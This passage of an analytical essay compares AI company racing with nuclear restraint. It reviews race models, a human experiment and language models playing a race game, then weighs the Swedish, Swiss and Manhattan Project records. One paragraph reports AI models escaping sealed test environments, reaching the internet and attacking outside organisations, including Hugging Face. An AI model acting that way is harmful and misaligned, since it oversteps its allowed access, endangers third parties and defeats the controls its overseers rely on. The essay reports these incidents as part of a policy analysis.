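In the model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Halving the share of its computing power that a company uses for research delays the end of the period by only about four months, because the company keeps acquiring chips.

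### Knowing how far rivals have got

An earlier model deals with what competitors know about one another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the best performer always won. In their version, the outcome also depends on luck. Two states each start with some level of research ability and give up part of it for safety. The state with more left over is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves its chances.

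Learning a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they find they are far apart, since the leader has room to be careful and the other has little hope of catching up, but they cut safety sharply to get ahead when they find they are close. On balance, public knowledge makes the race safer than secrecy does, unless decisiveness is so high that a tiny lead is enough to win, in which case the danger from close races outweighs the benefit.

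The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close rival and made the Americans speed up their satellite programme.

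CA23 doubts that Anthropic has even a month's lead, so the case of a close race is probably the relevant one for AI. Each state in this model chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot slow down when its rival does or punish a rival that speeds up. Information has another use when players can respond to each other.

### When two firms can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

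The two economists compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pauses until the safe level or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing until it draws level with the leader. If both firms are then above the safe level, they wait for it to catch up. Afterwards they advance together at the speed of safety research.

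Which strategy can last depends on the "effective hazard" of racing, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safe level worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. In the formulas below, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, *α* is how strongly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is how strongly it shrinks with its rival's.

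| Effective hazard | Which strategy is an equilibrium | Example with g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Both | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower limit reflects what the two firms gain by speeding up together, and the upper limit reflects what one firm gains by speeding up alone. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If *g* is 0.9 in the example, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A greater hazard favours pacing. Patience does too, because the worst risks of a race come later.

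In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but either racing or pacing can sustain itself. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing. Against a rival that follows the pacing strategy, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. A careful company that slows first is therefore taking a risk, because the result depends on its rival's strategy.

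Even the pacing strategy doesn't always produce a pause. If safety is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and races on. The firms in the model also count a disaster only as their own lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to others would find it easier to pace, which gives some support to having careful companies in the race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. The authors add a delay between developing a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then speed up unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. When the risk is low, pacing fails however short the delay. At intermediate risk it lasts only if the delay is short, and at high enough risk it survives any delay. The authors suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing progress before release. Some of the evidence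 that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment may be what rivals would need to trust one another.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, both stop in time. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, neither gains by stopping first, and they may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each thinks its rival is probably one that never stops. Better monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm that expects to notice quickly when its rival stops may wait for the rival to stop first.

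A leader that pauses may face a rival that keeps going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both race if they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause, though in some cases they must also trust each other.

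In a fourth case, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. Opponents of a unilateral pause have this outcome in mind. In the model, pausing is still the leader's best choice, because the leader fears catastrophe and its lead makes it likely to win anyway. A company with hardly any lead could not count on winning after a pause.

### Racing makes rivals race

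In these models, a player's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and its own behaviour can change what they expect of it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this point to criticise the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every intellectual task.

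The model starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then lowers two of them. Racing is worth less when both countries do it because it increases the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone is worth less because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. The table shows one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
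| Race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does, but with the new ones it is better only if the rival races. Racing still never does worse than holding back, so the case for holding back depends on a further benefit, which the paper argues international cooperation provides.

A country that races may convince its rivals that they must race too, or that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief that everyone will race could therefore be self-fulfilling. In 2025 the authors thought that a true race between states had not begun. They pointed to low government investment in the most advanced AI, the movement of researchers between countries and the number of models that anyone could download.

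The argument is harder to apply to companies, which were already competing when Anthropic entered. The paper also takes no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, which is close to Amodei's premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. In response, it argues that no actor is guaranteed to race, but it doesn't measure how much one actor's restraint changes another's behaviour.

### A race in the laboratory

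Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for such reactions in people. They recruited participants online, paired them, and had each play a company in a race for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

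A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The expected earnings below are calculated from the rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column shows what people chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Each player's earnings if both always choose Safe | Each player's earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
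|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the lowest risk, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so only the two groups playing at higher risk faced a dilemma. Those groups still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. The 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added it later and its members came from a different mix of countries. The difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

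The main findings come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as after the rival had chosen Safe. This is equally consistent with haste or caution spreading between players. But the pattern could also arise if some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In a separate analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

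The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

The game also differs from the AI case because a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so a careful player who lost was safe. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a hurried rival when they risk their own money, but not whether they would hold back to avoid harming everyone.

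### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people's choices covered the whole range.

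A rival's last move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the distance between the players. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, those figures rose to 50 and 63 per cent, so the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place.

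Such results probably reveal little about strategy. The researchers tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. When they gave it a table of the consequences of each choice, it chose Unsafe 61 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent, although the rules were the same. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but their choices are still poor evidence of how companies would behave.

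### What the models leave out

**Outside enforcers.** The players in these models usually have no higher authority over them. Gan's model includes a common rule that binds every company, but it doesn't explain who would impose the rule or catch those who cheat. Gan also considers the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. In the model, the accord does nothing to slow the race. A government with more leverage could change the players' payoffs, as the United States did when it sold cheap reactor fuel on condition that buyers not use it for weapons.

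In these models, each country or company is a single player with one set of aims. They therefore leave out domestic opposition, such as the split in Sweden's ruling party or the Swiss ministers who turned down their officers' plans after the French nuclear test. AI companies also face employees, investors and legislators who may want different things.

Most of the models fix the number of players at the start and keep them all in the race to the end. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can stop racing for good, but it stays in the market and keeps earning from its existing technology. Sweden, by contrast, gave up its nuclear weapons option entirely and put some of its weapons experts to work on disarmament. None of these models lets a player do anything useful after leaving the race, so they cannot show whether a careful company would do more good by quitting and working for limits from outside.

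## Where the comparison with AI companies holds and where it fails

History includes much that race models leave out, and historians have documented the Swiss and Swedish programmes well. But many specialists doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI.

### The debate over nuclear analogies

Leaders of AI companies often make the comparison. In 2023 OpenAI's founders wrote that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the agency as an example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear technology.

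AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons against applying the nuclear model to AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, it needs no scarce ingredient comparable to plutonium, and its strategic value increases gradually, whereas a country either has a bomb or does not. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that private companies dominate AI development. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models, while governments built two. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss verification in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They argue that inspectors can observe nuclear plants, which serve a narrow purpose, but that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that inspections would expose a country's military and economic secrets.

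Defenders of the comparison accept most of these differences. Hatz thinks nuclear history still offers useful concepts, warnings about what fails, and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that dangerous AI practices could acquire a stigma like the one attached to nuclear weapons, and that rivals could again reciprocate restraint. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, is encouraged that the rules against proliferation began weak and took three decades and several shocks to become strong. Matthijs Maas points out in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people forget the weapons countries abandoned, so restraint seems rarer than it is.

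Much of this disagreement is about what the analogy is for. Critics mainly object to copying nuclear institutions, but few defenders want to copy them unchanged. The two cases must be more alike if we want to predict how a cautious participant will behave than if we only want to borrow an idea. If Sweden held back because of something that AI companies lack, its example gives us no reason to expect them to hold back too.

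The line between peaceful and military nuclear work was also less clear than some critics suggest. Klyman and Piliero describe hard lines between the two and treat reprocessing as a step with no peaceful purpose. But AB Atomenergi planned a reprocessing plant for its power programme, and Erlander's party committee admitted in 1959 that nobody could clearly separate protection research from weapons design. A country could also benefit from being able to build a bomb without finishing one, as Sweden did when it used its option as a bargaining chip. AI development is more like an undecided nuclear programme than a finished arsenal.

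Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI companies with the Swedish or Swiss programme. Robichaud comes closest, drawing lessons for AI from nuclear restraint and mentioning Sweden in passing. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, but he names neither country. Hatz's review discusses neither programme. The comparison that follows therefore seems to be new, and no critic has tested it.

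### What they have in common

| Likeness | Sweden and Switzerland | Safety-focused AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| They justify their work by what others will do | The Swiss government expected tactical nuclear weapons to become ordinary equipment | Amodei expects powerful AI whether or not Anthropic builds it |
| Their safety research also builds capability | Protection research taught FOA how bombs work | Alignment research needs powerful models, and a better-behaved model is easier to sell |
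| Their promises depend on rivals | Switzerland would consider nuclear weapons only once the three-power monopoly ended | Anthropic no longer promises to pause if its rivals go ahead |
| They revise their commitments | Sweden's explicit ban on design research lapsed after two years | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than two and a half years |

After France and China tested bombs, the Swiss government made its own decision on nuclear weapons depend on a more distant condition, whereas Anthropic loosened its promise when other AI companies pressed ahead. Switzerland lost little by waiting, but a company that sells advanced models can't fall far behind without losing customers. A company's conditional promise is therefore less reliable than one might expect from the Swiss record.

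The closest parallel is between Swedish protection research and AI safety research, which carries more risk. FOA could learn a great deal about bombs without bringing Sweden any closer to having plutonium, which required a separate and expensive decision. An AI company does much of its safety research on models it has already built, and what it learns can go straight into the next product. Hatz describes a 2022 study by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. But successful alignment research also makes the model itself safer, which Swedish research on shelters would not have done for a Swedish bomb.

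### Trailing the leaders or setting the pace

Sweden's planners came to expect their first bomb 27 years after the American one, whereas Anthropic is at the front of AI development. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Later that month it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record.

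No government is known to have sped up its nuclear weapons programme because of Sweden's, but Sweden was so far behind that others had little reason to. Anthropic is a leading AI company, so we can't infer that its entry was equally harmless. For the same reason, a pause by Anthropic would matter more than Sweden's renunciation, which didn't change the superpowers' arsenals. A pause would take some pressure off Anthropic's rivals and might delay the most capable models.

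A leader also has more trouble arguing for limits. When Myrdal pressed for limits on the nuclear powers, Sweden had no arsenal to protect. A speed limit on AI might help Anthropic keep its lead, which makes the charge of "regulatory capture" easy to believe. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. When Anthropic proposes rules for everyone, its position is closer to that of the United States in 1946 than to Sweden's in 1965.

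### A product at every stage

An unfinished bomb earns no money, and Maas lists this lack of "intermediate profitable use cases" among the conditions that have helped people give up a technology. He thinks this condition is weaker or absent in AI.

Sweden planned to make plutonium for weapons in its power stations, but this tied the weapons programme to civilian energy only until light-water reactors became more economical. AI companies have not faced a similar split between commercial and dangerous work, because each model helps to pay for the next and customers want many of the abilities that make a model dangerous. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists find new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

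The nearest equivalent of a light-water reactor would be a type of AI that satisfied most customers, cost less and was poorly suited to dangerous uses. Companies would then have to justify the most capable models separately. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States still seeks agreements with nearly 50 countries under which those countries receive fuel for light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. They see no comparable dividing line in AI. Without one, the commercial pressure that helped to end the Swedish programme pushes AI companies to continue.

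### Harm that nobody decided to cause

An AI system can do harm while its developer is still testing it, whereas a nuclear bomb, accidents aside, does damage only when someone decides to use it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that OpenAI had switched off safeguards on the models that escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own past tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, and had broken into outside organisations.

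A promise to use the technology with restraint offers less protection with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Sweden could have kept bombs in a guarded store and relied on its government not to use them. As Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* explains, nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

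The difference between nuclear weapons and AI models favours careful companies in one respect. A Swedish bomb would have been as destructive as any other bomb of its size, but the danger of an AI model may depend partly on how its developer trains and tests it. If so, who builds it matters far more. Amodei's case for having careful companies at the front relies on this, and nothing in the Swedish or Swiss record is evidence against it.

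### Fissile material, chips and copies

A thief who copies a trained AI model has a working system, whereas one who stole all of FOA's files would still have needed a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Klyman and Piliero add that removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (training it a little further on new data) is cheap. A careful AI company can therefore help spread dangerous technology far more easily than Sweden could, even without meaning to share its work.

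The advanced chips on which companies train their models are the nearest equivalent of fissile material. One Taiwanese company makes most of these chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. Specialists disagree about how much control this allows. AI Frontiers points to large-scale smuggling of chips into China and to better algorithms that get more out of each chip. Baker is more hopeful, and argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that with some preparation, inspectors who checked chips would mostly face problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. But Baker's argument applies only to rules on AI development that needs enormous computing power, since algorithms and data are harder to track. Hidden chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

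Leaks also weaken the plan to gain a lead and then use it to make AI safe. Hatz reports that Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the American bomb project and concluded that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety work at the end.

### Who could make them stop

The United States has more direct power over Anthropic than it ever had over Sweden. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave some European organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, and lifted the order on 1 July. But the order restricted only who could use the model, so Anthropic could still build its next one.

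In 1960 the United States already had the bomb and lost nothing by discouraging a Swedish one. In AI, it now depends on private companies for its lead. McNamara notes that strict safety rules could slow those companies down, and that the government finds the military advantages of leading hard to resist. Because the United States wants to keep that lead, it is less likely to discourage a careful AI company than it was to discourage Sweden.

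The two neutral programmes also depended on public money and ended when they did not get it. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so a legislature that wants to stop them has to pass a law. Political deadlock, which was enough to hold back the Swedish programme, therefore lets AI companies carry on.

Employees can partly play the role that the opposition played in Sweden, as the open letters of 2026 suggest, because a company can't build models without them. But they are in a weaker position than voters because their pay and careers depend on the company. McNamara makes the related point that AI experts in general are more closely tied to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments were.

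### Is there a threshold AI developer?

A threshold state could soon build a bomb but has not. An AI company might try to imitate one by training a model and not releasing it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5. But the company is already past the threshold, because the model exists. The company can use the model internally to help build the next one, thieves can copy it, and it can do harm during tests.

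An AI company would come closer to Sweden's position if it kept the chips, data and staff for a more capable model but didn't train it. Irving's proposed pause would work roughly like this. This would be hedging in Levite and Dalton's sense, but harder to sustain than Sweden's. A plutonium bomb built in 1975 would have served Sweden's purposes about as well as one built in 1965, whereas an AI company that waited a year might find its rivals a generation ahead and its chips out of date.

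A cautious AI company would also have to decide where to stop. A nuclear test is a clear line, and in 1949 American aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test. According to the Modern War Institute article, there is unlikely to be such a signal when AI first far surpasses people. It can even be unclear whether a company has crossed a line it set itself. For example, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

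Rivals might not believe that the company had stopped. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. A new algorithm can bring a sudden advance, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025. Swedish leaders worried that finished bombs would make their country a target, but an AI developer might look like a target even if it had stopped just short of building a dangerous system.

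A group of states might reach the threshold together. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think Sweden cannot build the most advanced AI alone, and put Europe's working AI computing power at about a tenth of America's. They propose that medium-sized countries pool their chips, energy, talent and data, as does the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The partners would go past the threshold and build frontier models, partly to gain a say in how AI is trained and how fast it develops, which is close to Anthropic's reason for competing. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not automatically favour safety.

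### The scientists who feared a German bomb

The American bomb project of the Second World War is a closer precedent than Sweden for an AI company that joins the leaders of a race because it fears a worse rival. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. In 1939, fearing that Germany would build a bomb, he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. Many scientists later joined the American project for the same reason.

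Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in 1942. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, realised this towards the end of 1944. He had already heard General Leslie Groves, the project's head, remark that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that his whole purpose in being there had ceased to exist, and he left on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

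Rotblat later said the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined, as Byers (2002) recounts in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*.

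The Manhattan Project's leaders had never fully shared the scientists' reason for building the bomb. In May 1943 a military committee discussed using the first bomb against a Japanese fleet, partly because Germany would be more likely than Japan to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, the scientists did not know about this discussion. In March 1945 Groves and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but that the project would still need to continue.

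Szilard stayed and tried to influence the decision from inside. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before they could meet. Szilard then failed to persuade James Byrnes, the next secretary of state. In June 1945 he and six colleagues in Chicago proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before any military use. A panel of four leading scientists replied within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July about 70 scientists signed his petition to President Truman. The United States dropped the bombs in August.

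This record is evidence against the claim that expertise gets careful insiders heard when it matters most, since their influence came later. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes how many of them organised after the war and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy, and Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. But Szilard worked for a government that owned the bomb, while Anthropic's leaders decide for themselves whether to release a model. His experience is therefore a better guide for the company's employees than for its chief executive.

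Rotblat is the closest historical example of someone who stopped alone. Security officials forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so nobody knows how many might have followed. Employees of AI companies can speak more freely, so a public resignation could have more effect than his did.

The Manhattan Project scientists overestimated Germany's bomb programme. Anthropic isn't making that mistake about its American rivals, which exist and sell their models, but it could still overestimate a foreign project that it can't see. The scientists also had a clear occasion to reconsider when Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but very few did. AI companies may never get such an occasion, because new competitors keep appearing. A company that says it builds powerful AI only because others do would be more convincing if it said in advance what evidence would make it stop.
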